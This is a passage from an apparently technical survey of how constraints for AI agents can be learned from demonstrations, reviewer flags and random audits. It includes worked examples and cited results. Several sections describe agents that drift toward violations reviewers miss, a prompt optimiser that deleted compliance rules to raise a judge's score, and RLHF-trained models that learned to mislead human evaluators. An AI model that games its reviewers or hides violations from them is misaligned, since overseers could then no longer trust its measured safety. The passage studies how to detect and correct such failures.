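2. Keep the runs that earn at least as much reward as the matching demonstration, with an allowance for experts who aren't quite optimal.
3. Measure how far each state in those runs lies from the nearest demonstrated states, and treat any state beyond a threshold $d_r$ as a reliable violation.
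4. Train a classifier to separate the demonstrated states from these violations and those found in earlier rounds.

PUCL keeps the earlier violations so that the network still marks a region as forbidden after the policy has learned to avoid it. It also adds the state in each run that is closest to the violations already found, because a boundary close to the demonstrations would otherwise be hard to locate.

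The threshold $d_r$ determines how many states the method marks as violations. At zero, it marks nearly every state that no expert visited. If the threshold is too large, the method misses real violations. In a simple obstacle task, $d_r$ is roughly the distance the experts kept from the obstacle, which a developer might be able to guess. For a simulated running robot with 18 state variables, Peng and Billard instead guessed that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were violations, a prevalence that flags couldn't determine either. They concede that choosing the threshold can be tricky but think some such parameter is unavoidable, because many constraints fit the same demonstrations.

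In an earlier paper, Peng and Billard used the simpler correction for labels selected completely at random (SCAR). For demonstrations, SCAR requires experts and the policy to spend their time similarly across the permitted states. Peng and Billard later rejected this requirement as unrealistic in many environments. In the grid, for example, an unconstrained policy enters E in 32% of its runs and B in 6%, while the demonstration includes E but not B. If the rule permits B, no single labeling rate fits both cells. Instead of SCAR, PUCL assumes that acceptable and forbidden states divide cleanly and that high-reward states far from any demonstration are forbidden. It would therefore wrongly forbid a harmless shortcut that the experts never tried.

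This tendency to forbid too much appeared in a task where a robot arm had to avoid tall cylinders. The classifier marked 94% of the forbidden points, but only 48% of the points it marked were forbidden. The resulting policy broke the rule on just 0.47% of its steps. When the rule was a speed limit, PUCL's policy broke it on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the method of Malik and colleagues. Excess caution may do little harm when an arm has plenty of room, but it could make a crowded task impossible. The demonstrations came from simulated experts trained on the true constraint, so these tests don't measure how well PUCL works when demonstrations contain human mistakes.

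A policy's violation rate is also an indirect measure of the constraint it learned from. In their earlier paper, Peng and Billard re-ran Malik and colleagues' code on HalfCheetah, where a plain classifier had seemed worse than the maximum-likelihood method. The two learned constraints were about equally accurate. The classifier had given a probability of 0.5 to states that both the experts and the policy visited, so costs kept accumulating on acceptable behaviour. Because the budget was zero, the penalty weight $\lambda$ kept rising. Changing the classifier's threshold raised the policy's reward to the level reached with the maximum-likelihood method.

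### Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

If the reward is unknown, different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey of ICRL. Most methods avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known. But suppose an expert in the grid merely dislikes X, as if entering it meant losing 5 extra points. The expert would then take the demonstrated route with probability 68%, compared with 71% if X were banned, so a few demonstrations aren't enough to distinguish a preference from a prohibition.

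The same problem arises if the clerk always opens the invoice page before paying, simply from habit. Skipping the page would save time, so a learner whose reward measures only speed infers that skipping it is forbidden.

Even with the correct reward, the constraint that forbids everything the experts didn't do always has the highest likelihood. Methods therefore need a stopping rule, a size penalty or a distance threshold to keep the constraint small. Each of these adds information that the demonstrations don't contain.

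Demonstrations also don't reveal rules that people have no reason to break. In a larger grid that Scobee and Sastry tested, the true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The algorithm didn't infer the ban because the goal was to the right, so people would rarely have made that move even without it. The omission would matter if the robot were later given a goal on the left.

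### Demonstrators who break the rule

In Scobee and Sastry's method, a constraint that forbids X has zero likelihood if a single demonstration passes through X, even if a hundred others avoid it. Suppose the experts break the rule in 5% of episodes, as the agent does in the running example. A hundred demonstrations would then contain about five violations. Reviewers with a recall of 40% would remove two of them, and the remaining three would still prevent the method from inferring the rule.

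Neural methods fail more gradually. Liu, Luo and colleagues trained simulated experts and added random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. As this share rose on HalfCheetah, the learned policies broke the rule more often and earned less reward before breaking it. The method of Malik and colleagues was the most robust of the four tested, but its performance dropped significantly at 80%. Two methods that train a network to distinguish experts from the agent were especially vulnerable. Random actions are a mild test, because if experts take the same forbidden shortcut whenever they are busy, the violations are consistent and look like permitted behaviour.

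### States from which failure is unavoidable

Suppose a car must not hit a wall, and it is heading straight for it at 10 metres per second with no room to turn. If its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop. Safe demonstrations therefore never show the car 8 metres from the wall at that speed, just as they never show a collision.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that ICRL can learn to forbid every state from which failure is unavoidable, not just failure itself. A policy that never hits a wall also never enters a state from which hitting it is unavoidable, so forbidding those states too doesn't change which policies are best. Demonstrations of the best policies therefore can't distinguish between the two constraints. Control engineers call the larger set of forbidden states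 the backward reachable tube. With disturbances such as wind, it contains every state from which the worst disturbance could force a failure. The paper proves that an ideal learner recovers this tube, provided that the experts sometimes visit every state outside it.

Expert demonstrations rarely cover every situation, so Qadri and colleagues also simulated a car steering around a circular obstacle and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. The constraint learned from a car with weak steering and speed control covered a noticeably larger area than the one learned from an agile car, and each resembled the tube they computed separately. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. The researchers suggest that earlier work seemed to recover the true constraint because it mostly used agile systems.

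The difference matters when developers reuse a constraint on another system. If the car gets brakes that can stop it in 5 metres, the old constraint still keeps it 10 metres away, which is safe but loses reward. If the new car needs 20 metres, a policy trained on its dynamics can learn to brake earlier and stay out of the forbidden set, but a simple filter that only blocks the next step into that set would act too late. The payment agent could face a similar change if the bank starts allowing cancellations. When submitted payments were final, the experts' behaviour made every wrong submission look forbidden, but some of those mistakes could then be undone.

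Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics, then forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. This should avoid forbidding states that are dangerous only for the less agile systems, but they leave testing it to future work.

### Keeping a distribution over constraints

Since many constraints fit, a learner can keep several and give each a probability. Suppose that only X and B are in question in the grid, and that the four possible rules are equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

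| The rule forbids | After one demonstration through D, E and F | After a second one through B, avoiding X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 2% |
| Only B | 5% | 0% |
| Only X | 37% | 98% |
| Both | 53% | 0% |

After one demonstration, maximum likelihood would select "both", while the distribution shows that X is probably forbidden (90%) and that the evidence about B is weak (58%, up from 50%). To be 90% sure of covering everything the rule forbids, a developer has to forbid both X and B after one demonstration, but only X after the second.

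Larger problems need an approximation, such as VICRL, which Liu, Luo and colleagues introduce with their benchmark. Its network outputs a Beta distribution for the probability that an action is acceptable, and the spread of that distribution represents the uncertainty of the estimate. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) both have a mean of 0.5, for example, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.08. During training, the agent has to satisfy constraints sampled from these distributions, which makes it more careful where the estimates are uncertain.

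The table gives the share of test runs in which the policy broke the true rule. The demonstrations came from simulated experts that followed the rule.

| Task | Malik and colleagues' method | VICRL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed limit | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance to other cars | 41% | 31% |

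VICRL was safer in six of the seven tasks, but its violation rates in several of them would be far too high for most uses. Liu and colleagues measured the policies' violations and rewards, which don't show whether the network's probabilities are accurate, for instance whether predictions it makes with 90% probability are right nine times out of ten. Their later survey lists other methods for incomplete demonstrations, including a Bayesian one by Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) and a confidence-aware one by Subramanian and colleagues (2024).

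SafeQIL, the method of Papadopoulos and Vouros, handles unfamiliar states without recovering a constraint. It learns $Q(s,a)$, the total reward an agent can expect after an action, and limits that value in states unlike those the experts visited. The limit comes from the closest demonstrated state. Suppose the expert earned a reward of 1 there, the next demonstrated step has a value of 8, and the discount factor is 0.9. The limit is then $1+0.9\times 8=8.2$. If the agent's estimate for a shortcut is 12, training lowers it towards 8.2, but an estimate of 5 is left unchanged. In unfamiliar states, the agent also receives a safety penalty instead of the task reward, which gives it a reason to return to familiar states.

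Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that undemonstrated actions can't have a higher value than demonstrated ones if each state is classed as either safe or unsafe. They acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed when the classification is a probability, such as a network's estimate. SafeQIL also doesn't produce a cost function, so developers have nothing to compare with a 3% budget or reuse for another task.

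### Learning without unsafe data

Most of these methods need rule-breaking runs to compare with the demonstrations. Breaking the rule is acceptable in a simulator but not with real cars or payments. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) replaces the unsafe runs with imagined ones. Its method, CF-KKT, first uses the demonstrations to train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, then draws on two kinds of evidence.

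Demonstrations can show where a constraint lies. If an expert behaves optimally, any small change that would increase its reward must violate the constraint. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions express this mathematically. For example, if a robot would gain reward by moving further left but stops at a certain point, the boundary is probably there. This method can be very efficient when the form of the constraint is known. From one demonstration on HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues estimated a boundary at −2.98, when the true value was −3. Their estimate for a four-legged robot was less accurate, at −2.05, which they attribute to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well. This error happened to make the constraint stricter.

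The other kind of evidence comes from altered demonstrations. CF-KKT adds random noise to a short stretch of the expert's actions and predicts the result with a model. If the altered stretch would give a higher total reward than the original, including the estimated reward afterwards, it must break the rule somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it. The proof assumes a perfectly optimal expert, and the method also needs its model to be accurate away from the demonstrations, where it has no data.

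The argument shows only that at least one step breaks the rule, but CF-KKT raises the average cost of the whole stretch, much as RLSF copies a segment's label to all its steps. Zhang and colleagues defend this by reporting that a large share of the steps they checked did break the rule.

In four simulated mazes, they scored each learned forbidden region by dividing its overlap with the true region by the combined area of the two. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, and ICSDICE, a method that also had recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour, averaged 0.43. Every method's forbidden region was set to the 15% of the maze with the highest learned cost, so the scores measure how well each method located the region but not how well it estimated the region's size. On five simulated robots, CF-KKT's policies had 35% to 97% fewer violating steps than those of ICSDICE. On the four-legged robot with the boundary,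 CF-KKT averaged 15 violating steps per 1,000, compared with 82 for ICSDICE.

These results are encouraging for a method that uses only safe data, but it needs a known, differentiable reward, and developers had to set its loss weights separately for each environment.

### Adding a few flags

Flags can resolve some of the ambiguity in demonstrations. Suppose the clerk checks the account number and opens the invoice page in five demonstrations, and skipping the page would gain one unit of reward. Under the maximum-entropy model, an expert who was free to skip the page would do so 73% of the time. Five demonstrations without a skip therefore favour a ban on skipping by about 700 to 1.

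The agent's episodes, by contrast, suggest that skipping the page is allowed. As before, the agent skips the page but still checks the number in 300 acceptable episodes. Reviewers would flag 40% of these episodes if skipping were a violation, but only 1% if it were harmless. Each reviewed episode without a flag therefore multiplies the odds that skipping is harmless by $0.99/0.60=1.65$, and twenty in a row multiply them by about 22,000. If the two rules were equally likely at the start, combining this with the earlier evidence gives odds of about 31 to 1 that skipping is allowed.

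The choice of episodes matters because if the agent skipped both the page and the check, the learner can't tell which omission caused a flag. The result also depends on the error rates. A single false alarm among the twenty episodes would leave the odds at about 2 to 1 in favour of a ban. If reviewers would notice a skipped page only 5% of the time, twenty episodes without flags would multiply the odds against the ban by just 2.3, and the learner would keep the mistaken rule.

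Demonstrations can in turn reveal constraints that reviewers miss. If reviewers never notice wrong digits but the clerk always takes the time to check the digits, the demonstrations still suggest a rule. But if the agent starts deleting invoices, which earns no reward and wouldn't occur to an expert, a reviewer's flag may be the only evidence that this is forbidden.

None of the constraint-learning methods above combines demonstrations with flags in this way. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists a method by Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) that uses preferences, a different kind of human judgment. MAVRL comes closer because it can learn from stop signals and demonstrations together. But it learns a reward, which developers would still have to turn into a cost that they could keep within a budget.

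## Choosing what to review while the policy changes

Many of the corrections so far rely on the reviewers' recall, and even a careful measurement of it can become outdated during training. As an earlier example showed, average recall falls if the agent switches to violations that reviewers tend to miss, and training encourages that switch.

### How training lowers recall

Suppose the agent can take two shortcuts that break the rule, and each gains one unit of reward over acceptable behaviour. Reviewers again flag the obvious shortcut 75% of the time and the subtle one 5% of the time. If a manager removes the false alarms, a cost function trained on the remaining flags gives the shortcuts costs of 0.75 and 0.05. With a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 4, their adjusted rewards, compared with acceptable behaviour, are

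$$1-4\times0.75=-2 \quad\text{(obvious)},\qquad 1-4\times0.05=0.8\quad\text{(subtle)}.$$

Training therefore discourages the obvious shortcut but encourages the subtle one. In general, a violation that adds $g$ to the reward gives the policy a net gain on average whenever reviewers flag it with probability below $g/\lambda$, which is 25% here.

In the next table, each round has 10,000 episodes, and the first round has 250 violations of each kind. We assume that training multiplies each behaviour's frequency by $\exp(0.5\times\text{adjusted reward})$ each round, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%.

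| Round | Obvious | Subtle | True violation rate | Confirmed flags | Actual recall | Estimate assuming 40% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 40% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 19% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 0.5% | 9% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.0% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 6% | 1.2% |

After three rounds, the agent breaks the rule more often than at the start, but an operator who still assumes 40% recall would estimate its violation rate at well under the 3% budget. The reviewers are as careful as before. The table also keeps $\lambda$ fixed. An update based on confirmed flags would lower $\lambda$ starting in the first round, because 2.0% is already under the budget, and both shortcuts would then become more attractive.

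Automated evaluators have the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that correctly pointed out missing tax clauses but was marked wrong because of a corrupted label. A prompt optimiser then removed the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt. The agent's score rose, but it did its job worse. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhou in which a judge's pass rate rose during training while true accuracy stayed flat.

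Correcting for an evaluator's errors doesn't remove this problem if the correction uses old error rates. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) estimated an evaluator's error rates on held-out data, separately for each operating system, and used them to correct rewards during training. The correction works only while those rates stay accurate for the agent's episodes as the agent changes.

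### Human error rates before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports the best-known measurement with people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on an automatic stand-in for human ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems, because both have known correct answers. For each task, they sampled 250 questions and had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program.

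If we count a wrong output as a violation, recall is the share of wrong outputs that people didn't approve. Wen and colleagues measured it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the drop in recall.

| Task and training reward | Recall before | Recall after | All judgments wrong before | All judgments wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
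| Questions, reward specific to the task | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were correct hardly more often. The evaluators had not become lazier, since they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

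Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to replicate part of this study and failed, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. When they repeated the training with the general reward, full passages and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original study it had stayed near 50%.

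Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers argue that the setup is realistic because people with little time can't check long documents either, and many developers also shorten their inputs.

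Given the critique, the human measurements still hold for these particular models but are poor evidence of how much recall falls in ordinary training. The original setup resembles the subtle shortcut in that the reward model couldn't check the answers against the passage, so training could raise the score without making the answers more accurate. Recall is therefore most likely to drop where reviewers or the cost function can't detect what makes an action a violation.

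### Choosing cases that improve the cost function

New behaviour needs new labels, but people can't review every episode. Developers usually choose the episodes whose labels seem likely to improve the cost function most.

Chirra and colleagues' method, RLSF, counts a state as novel if it hasn't appeared in any episode already shown to a reviewer. After each round of data collection, the reviewer sees every episode with at least a set number of novel states. This focuses review on the states where a changing policy is most likely to expose errors in the cost function. Requests for labels decline automatically as the policy stabilizes.

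Exact states seldom repeat in a continuous environment, so RLSF groups similar states. It multiplies each state vector by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, which form a binary code. States with the same code are treated as the same state. With a 20-digit code, two state vectors separated by an angle of 2 degrees share a code about 80% of the time. A longer code distinguishes similar states better but makes more episodes look novel.

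In a test with simulated labels, novelty sampling used about 1,950 labels and beat methods allowed up to 2,000. Among those methods, choosing the episodes where the cost function's predictions were least certain worked better than choosing at random. The comparison used only three training runs per method.

Novelty sampling also depends on reviewers judging each state correctly the first time. If a reviewer passes an unchecked payment by mistake, later episodes that repeat its states no longer count as novel. Small differences that matter, such as one wrong digit in an account number, may not change the code.

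TraCeS selects episodes by the relative spread of their predicted cost. Its network predicts a distribution for the cost $\tilde c_t$ of each step, and the score of an episode is the standard deviation of its total cost divided by the mean:

$$\text{CV}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \operatorname{Var}(\tilde c_t)}}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\tilde c_t]}.$$

An episode with an expected cost of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.5. One with an expected cost of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.4 scores only 0.1, so the reviewer sees the lower-cost episode first. The formula also gives higher scores to episodes whose cost is concentrated in a few steps. Moving the same expected cost from one step to 100 equal steps, each with the same relative standard deviation, divides the score by 10.

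Low and colleagues compared this rule with random selection on 12 tasks, using 1,000 labeled episodes per run and a cost limit of 25. Random selection exceeded the limit on Hopper (31.1, compared with 18.0 for relative spread) and BallRun (30.8, compared with 24.3). Low and colleagues suggest that early episodes in these tasks can contain large, concentrated violations, so the choice of episodes to review matters more. Both rules stayed within the limit on the other ten tasks. Random selection had the lower cost on five, while relative spread earned more reward on eight. The rule therefore seems most useful for preventing occasional failures.

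Low and colleagues distinguish relative spread from disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. Ensemble methods send reviewers the cases on which the networks disagree most. Chirra and colleagues avoided ensembles because training several networks takes a lot of computation. The evidence that ensemble methods help is also mixed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Gleave and Irving in which selecting cases this way did no better than random choice for language reward models.

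That paper also explains why choosing reviews by disagreement can miss important errors. Averaging the networks' outputs cancels the part of their errors that makes them disagree but leaves the part they share. Five networks trained on the same flags would all give the subtle shortcut a cost near 0.05, so they would agree closely and no reviewer would see it. TraCeS could miss it too, because the relative spread could be low if the network were confident in its low estimate.

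### Why these cases can't measure the violation rate

Because these rules select episodes by features that the network can observe, they do little harm to training. If an unchecked payment is always a violation, reviewing more of them doesn't change the label, and the extra examples help the network learn the cost. But the selection also changes how common different episodes are in the labeled data, and therefore changes the violation rate in that data.

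Suppose developers review 400 of the 9,705 unflagged episodes in the running example, choosing those on which an ensemble of networks disagrees most, and find 60 violations. Applying that 15% rate to all the unflagged episodes would give an estimate of 1,456 missed violations, but there are only 300. If the networks instead agreed on most of the subtle violations, developers using the same rule might find only two, and the estimate would be 49.

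Weighting can't correct the estimate afterwards, because an inverse-propensity weight requires every episode to have had some chance of selection, and a rule that always takes the top 400 gives the rest no chance. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends analysing targeted high-risk samples separately for medical systems. It also warns that an automated judge can't refer failures it doesn't recognise.

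### Random audits

An audit avoids this problem by drawing episodes at random and reviewing them more carefully than usual. In the running example, auditors check the 295 flags, confirm 200, and then review 400 random unflagged episodes. They find 12 violations among the 400. The estimated number of violations is

$$200+9{,}705\times\frac{12}{400}\approx 491,$$

or 4.9% of all episodes. (The true number is 500.) The agent is therefore probably over its 3% budget, even though its flag rate was 2.95%. Chance has a large effect on a sample with so few violations, and the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. The next section turns such uncertainty into a bound.

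The audit also estimates the reviewers' error rates. Their recall is about 200/491, or 41%, and their false-alarm rate is 95/9,509, or 1.0%. Developers can use both in the prevalence correction, but only for episodes from the same policy.

Developers have to repeat the audit as training continues. In the third round of the two-shortcut example, 400 unflagged episodes would contain about 31 violations on average. Auditing them would give an estimated violation rate close to the true 8.1%, whereas the estimate using the old recall was 1.2%. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that developers don't usually run their most reliable human evaluations during training. The training loss and reward can then look good until somebody reviews the deployed system.

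Reviewers, like the agent, can change over time. Low and colleagues mention operators who become stricter. To tell the two changes apart, developers can have reviewers judge a fixed set of old episodes again. If recall is steady on the old episodes but falls on new ones, the agent's behaviour has probably changed.

Audit results can also correct the cost itself. Each audited episode stands for 9,705/400, or about 24.3, unflagged episodes, so developers can assign a cost of 24.3 to every violation the audit finds and a cost of 1 to every confirmed flag. For a violation that reviewers flag with probability $r(x)$, the expected cost is then

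$$r(x)\times1+\big(1-r(x)\big)\times\frac{400}{9{,}705}\times24.3=1.$$

Both shortcuts now have an expected cost of 1, whatever the reviewers tend to notice. But the signal is very uneven, because a dozen episodes account for more of the total cost than all 200 confirmed flags.

### Rare violations and stratified samples

The precision of an audit depends mainly on how many violations it finds. With 12 found, the estimated number of missed violations has a relative standard error of about 28%. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 100 findings, or about $100(1-u)/u$ reviews if a share $u$ of unflagged episodes are violations.

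| Violations among unflagged episodes | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Reviews for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 3,200 |
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 33,000 |
| 0.03% | 10,000 | 333,000 |

A small audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of language models as judges, reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and confirmed none, but its upper bound on the share of real false alarms is still about 12%. Of the 25, 22 were real errors of a different kind from the one the researchers had planted. Auditors and reviewers need to apply the same rule, or the audit will count correct flags as mistakes.

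Stratified sampling can make an audit more precise. Developers divide the unflagged episodes into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. If stratum $h$ has $N_h$ episodes and auditors find $k_h$ violations among the $n_h$ that they review, the estimated number of missed violations is

$$\sum_h N_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}.$$

Suppose the cost function marks 1,000 of the unflagged episodes as suspicious. These contain 200 of the 300 missed violations, and the other 8,705 episodes contain 100. Reviewing 200 episodes from each group should find about 40 violations among the suspicious episodes and two among the rest. Weighting each of the 40 by 5 and each of the two by 43.5 gives an estimate of 287 missed violations. Without the weights, scaling up 42 violations in 400 reviews to all the unflagged episodes would give an estimate of over 1,000.

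| Suspicious episodes reviewed | Other episodes reviewed | Standard error of missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| 400 drawn at random from both | | 84 |
| 200 | 200 | 71 |
| 120 | 280 | 66 |
| 380 | 20 | 208 |

The best division of reviews puts most of them in the stratum that looks safe, because it is much larger. Reviewing mostly suspicious episodes finds more violations for training, but makes the estimate less precise than one from a simple random audit. If developers reviewed only suspicious episodes, they would miss the violations that the cost function scores as safe, and training makes those more common.

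### When auditors miss violations too

The audit estimate assumes that auditors recognise every violation they review. In the example with obvious and subtle violations, about 62 of the 300 unflagged violations are obvious and 238 are subtle. If auditors caught all the obvious ones but only 10% of the subtle ones, developers would estimate 86 unflagged violations on average. Adding the 200 confirmed flags gives an estimated violation rate of 2.9%, just under the budget. If auditors instead caught every violation but also wrongly reported 1% of acceptable episodes, the estimate would be too high, at 5.9%.

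Extra time helps reviewers. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled in the same way as other evaluators.

Auditors should also not know what earlier reviewers decided. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a study of mammograms in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. An auditor who receives only unflagged episodes knows that nobody objected to them, so it is better to mix in some flagged ones.

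If the auditor is a language model, developers can make it solve the task before it sees the agent's work. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* found that this defence is limited by the judge's ability. On a task the judge couldn't solve, the defence made outcomes worse in both training runs.

A second auditor can help estimate what the first one missed. If their errors are independent, the total number of violations is roughly the product of their counts divided by the number they both found. But suppose each auditor catches every obvious violation and only 10% of the subtle ones. If both reviewed all 9,705 unflagged episodes, each would find about 86 violations, with about 65 in common. The formula would then give about 115 missed violations, when there are actually 300.

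Developers can also hide known violations in the audit and count how many the auditors catch. About 94% of the confirmed flags in this example are obvious, so if developers planted a random selection of them, the same auditors would catch 94% and appear highly reliable. But they would catch only 29% of the violations that reviewers had missed. Developers therefore need to plant subtle violations as well, such as ones from earlier audits or ones they have written themselves, and measure recall separately for each kind.

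## Putting label uncertainty into the constraint

An audit estimates the violation rate with a margin of error, while the budget is a single number. Developers can ignore the margin and compare the estimate with the budget, or require the policy to stay within budget even if the estimate is somewhat too low. The sensible choice depends partly on what they are uncertain about.

### Uncertain outcomes and an uncertain rule

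Suppose one agent fails to check the account number in 3% of its episodes, and everyone knows this is a violation. Another agent always checks the number but skips the invoice page in 30% of its episodes, and its developers think there is a 10% chance that the rule forbids skipping the page. Both agents have an expected violation rate of 3%, so both exactly meet a 3% budget.

Over the next 10,000 episodes, the forgetful agent will probably commit between 265 and 335 violations. The page-skipping agent will commit either none or about 3,000. By running more episodes, developers could estimate the forgetful agent's rate more precisely, but they still wouldn't know whether skipping the page is allowed. Statisticians call uncertainty about outcomes aleatoric and uncertainty due to missing knowledge epistemic.

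An averaged cost function hides the epistemic kind. Let $\theta$ be a candidate cost function $c_\theta$, weighted by its posterior probability (its probability given the labels), and let $J_c(\pi;\theta)$ be the policy's expected cost if that candidate is correct. Expected cost is linear in the cost function, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[J_c(\pi;\theta)\big]=J_c(\pi;\bar c),\qquad \bar c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[c_\theta(s,a)\big].$$

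A network trained to output $\bar c$ gives every skipped page a cost of 0.1. It would give the same cost if one skipped page in ten were certainly harmful.

Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty when they infer constraints from demonstrations. In their driving example, they estimate the share of people who would judge a lane change safe and represent uncertainty about that share with a Beta distribution, as in VICRL. More demonstrations narrow the distribution, even if people still disagree. They object that earlier Bayesian methods return the mean constraint, which may be looser than the true one and doesn't reflect how many demonstrations support it.

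The cost is one minus a low quantile of the distribution over the share of people who would approve, rather than one minus its mean. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, so using the mean would give both a cost of 0.10. At 90% confidence, the share is at least 0.77 under Beta(9, 1) and at least 0.86 under Beta(90, 10), so the costs become 0.23 and 0.14. If the mean stays the same, the constraint therefore loosens as evidence accumulates.

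### Five ways to write the constraint

To compare the options, suppose we have a complete record of a policy's actions and are uncertain only about the rule. The policy makes an unchecked payment in 1% of episodes, fails to save a receipt in another 1%, and skips the invoice page in another 18%.

| What the rule forbids | Probability | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only unchecked payments | 80% | 1% |
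| Unsaved receipts as well | 16% | 2% |
| Skipped invoice pages as well | 4% | 20% |

A **plug-in estimate** replaces the unknown cost function with a single guess $\hat\theta$ and requires $J_c(\pi;\hat\theta)\le d$. The violation rate is 1% under the most probable rule and 1.9% when averaged over the three rules.

An **upper confidence bound** is a value $U_{1-\delta}(\pi)$ that the true cost exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. The constraint is then $U_{1-\delta}(\pi)\le d$. For $\delta=5\%$, the bound here is 2%, because there is a 4% chance that the violation rate is above 2%.

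A **chance constraint** sets the probability of staying within budget:

$$P\big(J_c(\pi;\theta)\le d\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

That probability is 96% here. If developers compute the upper bound from the same posterior, the two constraints accept the same policies. But an upper bound can also come from sampling theory, which needs no prior probabilities. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses a chance constraint in robotics, and its planner accounts for how uncertain the learned constraint is.

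**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** is the mean of the worst share $\delta$ of the possibilities. The usual formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), is

$$\text{CVaR}_\delta=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max(0,\;J_c(\pi;\theta)-\nu)\big]\Big\}.$$

The worst 5% here consists of a 4% chance of a 20% violation rate and a 1% chance of a 2% rate, so the mean violation rate within it is 16.4%.

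A **worst-case constraint** requires $\max_{\theta\in\Theta}J_c(\pi;\theta)\le d$, where $\Theta$ is a set of plausible cost functions or error rates. If the set contains all three rules, the worst case is 20%.

| Constraint | Value for this policy | Within a 3% budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, most probable rule | 1.0% | Yes |
| Plug-in, average over rules | 1.9% | Yes |
| 95% upper bound | 2.0% | Yes |
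| Chance constraint, 95% required | 96% | Yes |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 16.4% | No |
| Worst case | 20% | No |

Now suppose the policy starts skipping the invoice page in every episode, so every episode is a violation under the last rule. The 95% bound is still 2% and the chance of being within budget is still 96%, because neither depends on how far the policy exceeds the budget under that unlikely rule. The average rises to 5.1%, so a constraint on the average rejects the policy, while the 95% bound still accepts it. CVaR rises to 80%. A 99% bound would have rejected the policy even before this change, so the choice of $\delta$ can determine whether a policy is accepted.

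The worst case ignores probabilities, so it depends on which rules are in the set. If the set includes a far-fetched rule that forbids all payments, no useful policy can meet the budget. CVaR is less sensitive to such rules but requires probabilities that developers may not be able to justify.

Developers also have to choose which kind of uncertainty a risk measure covers. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls the CVaR of losses from operating a large battery, and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works with quantiles of the total cost. Both concern bad outcomes under a known cost function, so neither would help if that function were wrong. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) addresses epistemic uncertainty by balancing the risk of having misunderstood the task's objective against expected return. A follow-up, *Policy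 Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), notes that the probabilities of different objectives can come from demonstrations, from preferences between them, or from an objective a person wrote down. Both papers deal with unknown rewards, but developers could apply the same idea to unknown costs.

### Upper bounds from audits

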